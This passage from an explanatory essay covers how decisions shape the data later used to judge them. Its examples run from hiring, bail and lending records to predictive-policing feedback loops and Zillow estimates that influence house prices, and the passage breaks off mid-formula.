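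The managers see four successes for every failure and conclude that the interviews work. The bottom row stays empty however long they keep records, because they never see how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the firm had hired and trained those 800 applicants, 640 would have succeeded. That is 80%, the same rate as among the people hired, so the interviews did not improve selection.

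Suppose a manager traces the rejected applicants to similar jobs at firms that offer no training and finds that 70% succeeded. She could easily credit the interviews with a ten-point improvement that came entirely from the training.

The 160 successes mostly reflect the base rate, the share of applicants who would have succeeded anyway. In a harder job, where only 10% of applicants would succeed, an excellent test might raise the success rate among those hired to 30%. The managers would then see 140 failures among 200 employees and might well abandon the test.

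The selection ratio, or the share of applicants a firm accepts, also affects what managers see. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants would succeed, and the firm ranks them all with a weakly predictive test. Of the top 200, 170 would succeed, as would 225 of the next 300 and 305 of the bottom 500. If the firm hires the top 500, its managers would see a success rate of 79%. If it hires only the top 200, they would see a higher rate of 85%, but they wouldn't see that the number of good applicants turned away had risen from 305 to 530.

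Memory may make this worse. Einhorn and Hogarth argue that people tend to remember outcomes as counts, because working out a rate also requires attention to the times when the event did not happen. The managers can recall 160 good colleagues but cannot recall the 640 strangers who would have been just as good.

Even someone who sees every outcome can be misled if he treats people according to his predictions. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who gives the best service to the customers he expects to tip well. If good service brings larger tips, his predictions come true. He could test them by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but he would lose money if his judgement was sound, so he may choose not to even if he understands the problem.

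### Checking test scores among the people hired

A firm that scores its applicants can at least check whether the employees with higher scores perform better. Here the difficulty is that it hired people with high scores, so the scores vary little among them, and a small range of scores tends to produce a weak correlation with performance. Psychologists have a standard correction for this:

corrected r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

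In this formula, r is the correlation among employees, and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among employees. If r is 0.2 and u is 2, the corrected correlation is about 0.38.

The correction assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line, with the same scatter around the line at every score. But a job might require a minimum typing speed, with everyone above it doing equally well and everyone below it failing. If the firm uses a typing test to hire only people above the minimum, the correlation between score and performance among them is zero. The corrected correlation is zero too, although the test is very good at screening out people who can't do the job. In *Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues at Amazon warn that such corrections can err in either direction when their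 assumptions fail. They consider the problem especially serious for machine-learning models, which can overfit the data on existing employees.

The weighting in their title is an alternative. If applicants of a certain kind had a one-in-ten chance of getting the job, each one hired counts as ten applicants in the analysis. This works only if the analyst knows what influenced the hiring decisions and every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired, because a firm that never hires a certain kind has no such employees to weight.

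### The mistakes that experience corrects

A firm soon gets evidence when it hires the wrong person but gets none when it rejects the right one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this asymmetry biases anyone who learns by repeating what has worked. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

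For example, a recruiter hires one graduate from each of 100 colleges. All the colleges are equally good, and 70% of their graduates would succeed. By chance, 30 of the new employees fail, and she never hires from their colleges again, but she continues to hire from the other 70. At first she overrates those 70, because each has a perfect record, but further hires bring her estimate down to the correct 70%. Her estimate for the 30 abandoned colleges stays at zero. Averaged over all 100 colleges, her estimate settles at 49%, and her later hires will not raise it. Her mistake doesn't visibly worsen her results, since 70% of her new employees succeed, as they would have if she had hired from every college.

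*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that a bias remains even if a bad impression leads people to sample less rather than stop sampling. Suppose that after the first round, the recruiter hires one more graduate from each college that disappointed her and nine more from each of the others. On average, her records will then show a success rate of 35% for the first group and 73% for the second. The average over all the colleges is about 62%, still well below the true average.

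*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* cites good experimental evidence for the effect in individuals, and field data in which it can explain how much risk executives take. Psychologists have also used it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who expects strangers to cheat will avoid dealing with them, and so won't meet the honest ones.

Denrell and March found that the bias is strongest against risky and novel options. Risky options are more likely to make a bad first impression because their results vary, and people are often clumsy with anything new. They also found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias. A forgetful recruiter would return to some of the 30 colleges and discover her mistake. The drawback, as Denrell and March point out, is that she would also keep returning to colleges whose graduates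 really were unsuitable.

### What lenient judges reveal

In the United States, a judge often has to decide whether a defendant will await trial in jail or at home. The court learns whether the defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes exist only for the cases that a decision let through. Any test of whether an algorithm would choose better than judges has to deal with selective labels, because the algorithm would release some of the people whom the judges jailed.

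Estimating a jailed defendant's risk from released defendants with similar files can be misleading, because the judge may have seen something that isn't in the file. Suppose two men have identical records, but one arrives in court with his employer and family and the other arrives drunk. The judge releases the first and jails the second. If the second man is in fact riskier, an analyst who treats the two as equally risky will underestimate the danger of releasing him, and an algorithm that would release both will look better than it is.

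*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions that would remove this difficulty. The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision is unrelated to what they would do if released. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of defendant has some chance of being released and some chance of being detained. For cases where judges use unrecorded information, the paper instead derives a range of possible values for certain measures of error.

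Researchers can also use differences between judges to recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and missed their hearing | 105 | 180 |
| Jailed | 300 | 100 |

Because the assignment was random, the two groups of defendants should be alike. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 200 people account for the extra 75 missed hearings. This suggests about 37.5% of them would miss a hearing, a figure that no amount of data from the strict judge's court could provide.

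Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same kind of difference to test algorithms, in a method they called contraction. The analyst starts with the 900 people the lenient judge released, all of whom have recorded outcomes. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the analyst removes the 200 with the highest scores, as if the court had jailed them. This leaves 700, the number the strict judge released. If only 80 of them missed their hearing, compared with 105 for the strict judge, the algorithm would have done better without jailing more people.

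Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one of their simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce that share by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are estimates, since no court had put the policy into effect. Kleinberg and colleagues also recognised that judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict. For example, a judge who worries mainly about violence can seem incompetent to an analyst who counts only missed hearings.

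The estimates depend on several assumptions.

- The judges receive comparable cases. If the court sends the most serious ones to its strictest judge, the comparison fails.
- Judges affect the outcome only by jailing or releasing people. This is false if the lenient judge also arranges for defendants to get reminders about their hearings.
- One person's release does not change what another person does. Two friends who would skip town only together would break this assumption.
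- For the figure of 37.5%, the lenient judge must release everyone the strict judge would. If they disagree about who is dangerous, the 75 additional missed hearings are the difference between two mixed groups, and 37.5% may not be the risk of any actual group.

Contraction does not need the last assumption, but strictly speaking, it tests a combined policy in which the lenient judge jails 100 people and the algorithm picks the next 200 to jail. It tests the algorithm alone only if the algorithm would have jailed the same 100. Neither method can show what those 100 would have done if released, so the data cannot support a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

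*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even if the data include everything the decision-maker saw. It suggests using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. For example, if every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, an analyst might assume that such people would have missed their hearings. This is reasonable if the judges agree because they have learned from experience. But they may never have released such people, in which case the analyst would be recording a shared prejudice as if it were outcome data.

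### The missing repayments

Loan officers create the same gap. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a microlender that was considering using machine learning to approve loans. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, he could check the repayment records to see which decision was right, but there were no such records for loans that officers had refused. He could therefore test whether the model would save the lender money by being stricter, but he had no direct way to test whether it could safely approve more applicants.

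D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that avoids part of this problem. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants between officers who see the model's advice and officers who don't.

| | Officers alone | Officers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans repaid | 450 | 530 |
| Loans in default | 50 | 70 |
| Applicants refused | 500 | 400 |

Nobody knows how many people in each group would have repaid a loan, but this number, N, should be about the same in both groups because the lender divided the applicants at random. The officers working alone wrongly refused N − 450 people, and those with advice wrongly refused N − 530, which is about 80 fewer whatever N is. The advice therefore prevented about 80 wrong refusals but led to 20 more defaults, and the lender can decide whether that is a good exchange. D'Amour notes that defaults mostly hurt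 the lender, while wrong refusals mostly hurt the applicant.

The calculation works only for decisions that somebody made. If the model alone would approve 150 people whom the officers refused, anywhere from 0 to 150 of them would repay. Combining both halves of the trial can narrow the range, because each set of officers may have approved some people whom the other would have refused.

A lender's records can leave a very wide range of possible default rates among all applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. From the 390,644 applications in the sample, LendingClub made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, a rate of about 16%. The rate among all applicants would have been about 2% if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and about 89% if none would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but repayment records alone can't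 rule out any rate between them.

Weighting the accepted borrowers more heavily would not solve this. In the same sample, none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 (46% of the total) received a loan. An analyst could extrapolate from the rise in the default rate as scores fall towards 660, but the trend might steepen or flatten below that point, and there would be no way to tell which from these records. The two groups' data are also recorded differently. For example, the amount recorded for an approved loan may be less than the borrower asked for, whereas a rejected application shows the full request. Even comparing accepted and rejected applicants who look alike on paper may therefore be unreliable.

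Lenders have long used methods known as reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. These methods usually assume that a relationship found among borrowers also holds for refused applicants. Crook and Banasik tested such an assumption in 2004 and, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), found that it held only under narrow conditions. That paper is about automated trading, where the problem is easier because a trader who decides against buying an asset can still watch its price. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes rejected cases whose outcome exists but is hidden from those whose outcome never comes into existence. A loan that was never made is the second kind, because it has no repayment history.

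Evaluators can also use a model to predict the missing outcomes and then evaluate decisions on the completed data. If the same model, or one trained on the same borrowers, made the decisions, the same errors may appear in both the decisions and the predicted outcomes. For example, the model might refuse a group of reliable applicants and then predict that they would have defaulted, so an accuracy check would count all of those refusals as correct.

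The gap can also hide unequal treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for everyone who applies. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. The lender approves 800 people from the first group and 400 from the second, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. An audit of the loans would find the same repayment rate in both groups, but the lender has refused 80 people in the first group and 440 in the second who would have repaid.

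Retraining may leave such mistakes in place permanently. Imagine a lender that approves applicants with a predicted repayment rate of at least 80%. People in a certain town normally repay 90% of the time, but the local factory closes for a year and the rate falls to 75%. The retrained model predicts 75% for the town, so the lender stops lending there. The factory reopens, but the prediction stays at 75% because the lender has no new borrowers in the town. A prediction of 10% would have remained for the same reason. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a lender who learns only from accepted applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the model that would be performatively stable if all the outcomes were visible. The paper's remedy uses the features on rejected applicants' applications, which the lender still has.

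### When the price of a loan causes the default

A lender can avoid some of these gaps by lending to risky applicants at a higher price. Citron and Pasquale (2014) describe in *The Scored Society* how credit scores moved American mortgage lending from screening out people who seemed unlikely to repay towards charging them according to their risk. In 1995 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that borrowers needed a score of at least 660, on a scale from 300 to 850, for their loans to count as prime. People with lower scores got "subprime" offers. Lenders then had repayment records for many more people, but the price of a loan can affect whether the borrower repays it.

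A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $323 a month at an interest rate of 10% and $398 at 25%. Someone who can afford $350 a month will repay the loan at the lower rate and default at the higher one. Citron and Pasquale warn that scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate". Suppose a lender has 1,000 equally reliable borrowers and uses a worthless score that labels half of them risky, then charges that half the higher rate. If 10% of borrowers default at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one, the "risky" borrowers will default 50% more often than the others, and the score will appear to be predictive.

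A lender may also refuse the applicants with the lowest scores, charge those in the middle more, and offer good terms only to those at the top. It would then have no repayment data for the applicants it refused, and its higher prices would have made repayment worse in the middle group. A model fitted to this data could overstate how much riskier the middle group is than the top group, which would seem to justify the higher prices.

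Discrimination can also affect the data before a lender sees an application. Citron and Pasquale point out that if discrimination lowers people's scores, they will find it harder to pay their bills. Their late payments may then go into scoring models as neutral evidence of unreliability. An auditor who compared the scores with payment records would find that they agreed, because the discrimination had influenced both.

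Citron and Pasquale make a legal argument for oversight of scoring and do not measure how many defaults the scores cause. They blame secrecy for much of the difficulty of measuring this, since nobody outside the scoring companies can audit the algorithms. But they cite a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. A person with scores of 640 and 690 could be subprime to one lender and prime to another. If chance determined which bureau each lender consulted, a researcher could compare how often such people later defaulted under prime and subprime terms, and estimate how many defaults the worse terms had caused. Lakkaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison between strict and lenient judges.

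## Decisions that determine what is recorded: predictive policing

A lender knows which applicants it refused, but the police don't know that a record is missing when nobody reports a crime and no officer sees it. Americans reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police in 2022, according to government figures cited in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation by the American news organisation The Markup. Software that learns from police records therefore predicts which crimes will be recorded, and the police can change which ones are recorded by moving their patrols.

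*The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018) lists four ways police learn of a burglary. A member of the public calls them, an officer notices a sign such as a forced door, an officer catches the burglar in the act, or a traffic stop turns up evidence of the crime. The last three depend on where officers are, so extra patrols can raise an area's recorded crime even if its actual crime stays the same, as they did in Captain Deployment's random hotspots.

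The effect should be much weaker for crimes with a victim who calls the police. Victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it depend far more on patrols.

The best-known forecasting system, PredPol, grew out of a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate at a place at time t as

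λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the place's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier recorded crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers. Officers then patrol the places with the highest predicted rates, each a box about 500 feet square. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why this works better for earthquakes: "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers can be in only a few places at once, and the forecasts partly determine which places those are.

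### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop as an urn of coloured balls. In the model, one officer covers two districts, each represented by its own colour.

1. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the district of that colour.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

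The share of balls in a district's colour is both the model's estimate of that district's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there. In the basic version, all the data come from the officer's discoveries. Ensign and colleagues assume that he discovers crime at its true rate wherever he goes, so he is not prejudiced in this model.

Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the quieter district and 11% of the time in the busier one. The urn starts with one ball for each district. The table shows a case where the first three discoveries happen to come from the quieter district.

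| Crimes discovered | Balls, quieter / busier | Chance of a patrol in the quieter district | Chance that the next discovery is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 1 | 2 / 1 | 67% | 65% |
| 2 | 3 / 1 | 75% | 73% |
| 3 | 4 / 1 | 80% | 78% |

The officer now spends four days in five in the district with less crime, and that district's lead in discoveries is likely to grow. A run like this, with the first three discoveries all in one district, happens about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if a fair coin decided where the officer went.

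When the two crime rates are equal, the share of balls settles at a random value. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that this value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If each district starts with one ball, every final share is equally likely, so in half of such cities, one of two identical districts would end up with at least three-quarters of the patrols.

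If the urn instead starts with 30 balls for one district and 10 for the other, perhaps because of past policing, the first district's final share averages 75%. On average, the loop neither enlarges nor corrects an inherited bias. The bias would not be visible in the records, because with equal crime rates, a district that gets 75% of the patrols supplies 75% of the discoveries, as the model predicted. The same match would occur under any division of the patrols, so every division is performatively stable.

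Ensign and colleagues proved that when two districts have different crime rates, even rates as close as 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. They assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give that district 52% of patrols.

However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn starts with one ball for each district, the quieter district has more balls in roughly 30% of cases after 10,000 discoveries, which would take a single officer about 250 years. For two nearly equal districts, chance early discoveries matter far more in practice than the long-run limit.

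The drift is faster when the districts differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated two regions of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The urn started with 609 balls for the first region and 379 for the second, one for each past incident in police records, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending the whole force to the first region, which had 56.7% of the incidents.

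### How much residents' reports help

Police records also contain crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these to the urn with weight w_r and give discoveries the remaining weight, w_d. The urn settles when a district's share of patrols, x, equals its share of new records:

x = (w_d·d_A·x + w_r·r_A) / (w_d·[d_A·x + d_B·(1 − x)] + w_r·[r_A + r_B])

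where d_A and d_B are the rates at which the officer discovers crimes in the two districts, and r_A and r_B are the rates at which residents report them. If residents also report at the true rates of 11% and 10%, the busier district's share comes out as follows.

| Weight on residents' reports | Busier district's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% (correct) |

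Reports cannot entirely remove the error, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but in the Oakland example a modest weight on reports removes most of it. Equal weights would send about 60% of patrols to the first region instead of 56.7%.

The loop gain explains why. It is the share of an error in a model's output that returns to the model after one trip round the loop. If two districts have equal crime, the gain in this urn equals the share of new records that come from the officer's own discoveries. With equal weights that share is one-third, because residents report from both districts every day while the officer sees only one. If a district gets 60% of patrols when it should get 50%, it supplies 53.3% of the next records, so a third of the error returns. If officers discover only 6% of recorded crimes, the gain is 0.06 and the loop has little effect, but for drug possession the gain may be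 close to 1.

This calculation assumes that residents of both districts are equally willing to report crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that dropped this assumption. The simulation used victims' reports, and districts where fewer victims went to the police got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true level of crime. This error arises even without feedback. Patrols may also change how willing people are to report. The Markup cites a study in which more police use of force in New York neighbourhoods led to fewer calls to the city's information line. If the same happened with crime reports, heavy policing would make an area look safer.

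### Discounting discoveries from heavily patrolled places

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball after each discovery and recording the crime only if the two colours differ. This discards more of a district's discoveries the more often officers visit it.

Suppose the quieter district gets 900 of 1,000 visits and the busier one gets 100. If the officer discovers crime on 10% of visits to the first and 11% of visits to the second, the raw records contain 90 crimes for the quieter district and 11 for the busier one, about eight times as many for the quieter district. The correction keeps one-tenth of the 90, which is 9, and nine-tenths of the 11, which is 9.9. The ratio is now 10 to 11, which matches the discovery rates. Survey statisticians do much the same when they give less weight to people who were more likely to enter the sample.

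Ensign and colleagues filter only the incidents that patrols discover, because reports from residents don't depend on patrols. They also tested the method on PredPol's published algorithm, which they left unchanged. In 300 simulated years of policing in Oakland, the ordinary forecasts varied wildly from run to run, while the filtered ones were still noisy but varied around the correct shares.

The filter adjusts for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. If officers search twice as many people per visit in one district and discover twice as much crime as a result, the corrected records will still show twice as much crime there. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) found that many American jurisdictions had built forecasting systems on data from documented periods of racially biased and sometimes unlawful policing. Ensign and colleagues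 acknowledge that their solution may fail when discoveries and reports don't accurately reflect true crime.

### The Oakland simulation of 2016

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), an earlier study that did much to start this debate. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with a measure of drug crime that didn't come from the police, so they estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over Oakland. They did this by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a statistical replica of the city's residents.

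Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Compared with white residents, it would have directed patrols at Black residents at roughly twice the rate and at people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

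Up to this point, the algorithm was only reproducing a pattern already in the records, without feedback. In the second part, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeted patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in a square by 20%, and added those extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than in the original run. This shows how the algorithm responds to extra observed crimes, but it doesn't measure how many more crimes real patrols find, because the 20% was an assumption.

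Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests, and that it doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. The Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. She had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure of it, and the feedback result did not depend on that measure being right.

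These are good answers to the charge that the study was careless, but they don't show how far its results apply to burglary or car theft, where most records come from victims and the loop gain should be much lower.

### The reply from Los Angeles

Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, made this his main defence. He argued that police bias against victims lowers an area's predicted risk, while bias against suspects raises it. An officer biased against a victim may record a burglary as vandalism or discourage the victim from filing a report. If the bias is against a suspect, the officer may record a more serious crime than he saw. Since victims report most recorded crime, Brantingham expected bias to lower predicted risk more often than it raised it, and so usually to lead to too little policing of minority areas.

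Brantingham also simulated about 600 crimes and randomly removed or added between 2% and 20% of them. The estimates mostly stayed within their normal range of variation unless he removed around 20% or added more than 5%. A bias within that range can still matter, because a constant bias, unlike random variation, does not average out over time. As he acknowledged, the simulation also spread the errors evenly and included no patrols, so it did not test the feedback loop.

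In a field experiment reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), three divisions of the Los Angeles police gave officers a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol when they weren't answering calls. Each day's map was chosen at random from one made by an algorithm and one made by a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps were better.

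Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined the trial's arrest records. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the trial's other days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days.

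| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst / algorithm | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in boxes, analyst / algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes. This is plausible, since officers had instructions to patrol both kinds of box. But if officers had looked harder in the algorithm's boxes, they would have recorded more crimes and made more arrests, so the ratio of arrests to crimes might not have changed. The analysis counted all types of crime together, so it can't separate crimes that residents reported from crimes that officers found. Counting only residents' reports would have been a better test.

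The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have relied on the same biased history, so equal shares of arrests don't show that either method was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Semsar and colleagues point out that the study also did not examine where police became concentrated after long use of the system. Daily randomisation is poorly suited to measuring this, because crimes recorded on one day can enter the data used to make both maps on later days.

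The result is still good evidence that a system forecasting these three crimes does not have a large, immediate effect on who gets arrested. Brantingham and colleagues warned that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system relied on arrests, or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

### Accuracy when nobody acts on the forecast

Patrols can deter crime or discover more of it, so any check on forecasts that officers follow can be biased in either direction. Plainfield, New Jersey, accidentally provided a way around this problem because its police bought PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, but hardly used it. Officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes in 2018, and officials said even those visits were coincidences.

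The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the unvisited boxes with crime reports. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6% matched a reported crime of that type in that place and shift. Of about 10,000 burglary forecasts, 0.1% did.

These percentages make the software look worse than it was. Only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults occurred, so even if each had matched a different forecast, the success rate would have been 2.4%. The share of crimes that were forecast is more informative. The forecasts matched 20 of the 139, or 14%, and 8 of 116 burglaries, or 7%. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. It would be fairer to compare the forecasts with boxes chosen by an experienced officer, but nobody recorded such choices. The police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers thought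 their own knowledge gave them similar predictions.

The Los Angeles trial suggests the algorithm can do better than analysts at finding places with reported crime, while Plainfield suggests this may be of little use in a small city. *Was the pope to blame?* reports a small trial with visible but statistically inconclusive reductions in crime. It also quotes the US National Academies' view that there are too few rigorous studies for firm conclusions.

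The loop may have had little chance to start outside Plainfield, too. The Markup (2021) had earlier examined more than 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American police and sheriff's departments and found that they fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, in which case the skew couldn't have distorted later records.

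### Withdrawals, bans and what replaced the software

Several cities had abandoned such systems by then. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Oakland set aside $158,400 for PredPol but cancelled the contract after a committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year.

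In 2023 Wired revealed that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, a police technology company that had already bought a rival system, HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. HunchLab's designers had tried to address over-policing directly. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* notes that they could reweight forecasts where policing might do more harm than good.

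The practice continues under other names. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes hotspot mapping as a current use of AI and cites a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police, in England, as a deployed example. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places.

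Going back to ordinary hotspot maps would keep the loop, because those maps also send officers where past records are densest. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches using crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days of patrols in eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood they patrolled.

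On average, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it divided police most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods. But the distribution of police across individual neighbourhoods became more unequal over time under PredPol in all eight scenarios. It also became more unequal in six scenarios with hotspot maps based on the latest month of records, and in three with maps based on a longer history.

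The direction of the racial bias also depended on which crimes the records included. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the simulation used only aggravated assaults, and towards white ones in most scenarios when it used all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's database as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so the simulation can't show which neighbourhoods Baltimore's police over-patrol. But it suggests that a city should test its own records before assuming that Oakland's pattern applies.

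## Outcomes that copy the model: house prices, option prices and labels

A burglary happens whether or not the police hear of it, but the value of a house is harder to establish. The best evidence is the price that a buyer and a seller agree on, and both may have looked up a computer's estimate first. If they did, an analyst who checks the estimate against the price is partly comparing the estimate with itself.

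Suppose people would value something at T on their own, but give weight α to a model's estimate M. Their judgement J is

J = (1 − α)T + αM

and the error that an analyst measures is

M − J = (1 − α)(M − T)

If people would have valued a house at $500,000, the estimate is $540,000 and α is one-half, the house sells for $520,000. The analyst records an error of $20,000 instead of $40,000, even though the model contains no more information about houses. The buyer has paid $20,000 too much. If α is 1, the measured error is zero however bad the estimate was.

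### Zillow's estimates and the prices people agree on

The American property website Zillow publishes an automatic valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Zillow gives its median error as 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for other homes. One likely reason for the difference is that the algorithm uses the seller's asking price as soon as there is one. Zillow used to leave asking prices out deliberately, while its competitor Redfin included them, according to the property news site Inman (2017). The lower error therefore partly reflects the seller's opinion, which may itself have been based on an earlier Zestimate.

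Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, measured how much Zillow's estimates influence sale prices. They collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. A good house tends to have both a high estimate and a high price, so comparing the two would not show whether the estimate had affected the price. But Zillow changed its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and each time the estimates of most homes jumped. Buyers are unlikely to have changed how they valued a feature such as a second bathroom in the same way on the same day, so the researchers used the part of each jump that came from a home's recorded features as a natural experiment.

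A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, with the asking price held constant. The asking-price figure comes from 17,364 listings, and it falls to 0.579% when the researchers use only the month before and the month after each update. The sale-price figure is less certain. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require people to disclose sale prices, and without the June update it drops to 0.054% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

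### How fast an error fades

The estimates for other homes depend on these prices, which creates a feedback loop. Fu and colleagues simulated this loop with 10,000 similar homes. Suppose, under their rules, that Zillow overestimates every home by $10,000.

1. Sellers ask $7,330 too much.
2. The algorithm treats the high asking price as news and raises its estimate again, so the error on listed homes grows to about $14,100.
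3. Buyers pay about $1,150 too much.
4. The algorithm averages recent asking and sale prices, after scaling the asking prices down slightly, to value homes that are not for sale. If it uses equal numbers of each, the new error is about $4,200.

About $4,200 of the original $10,000 has come back, so the loop gain is about 0.42. If the gain is g, an initial error e shrinks to

e × gⁿ

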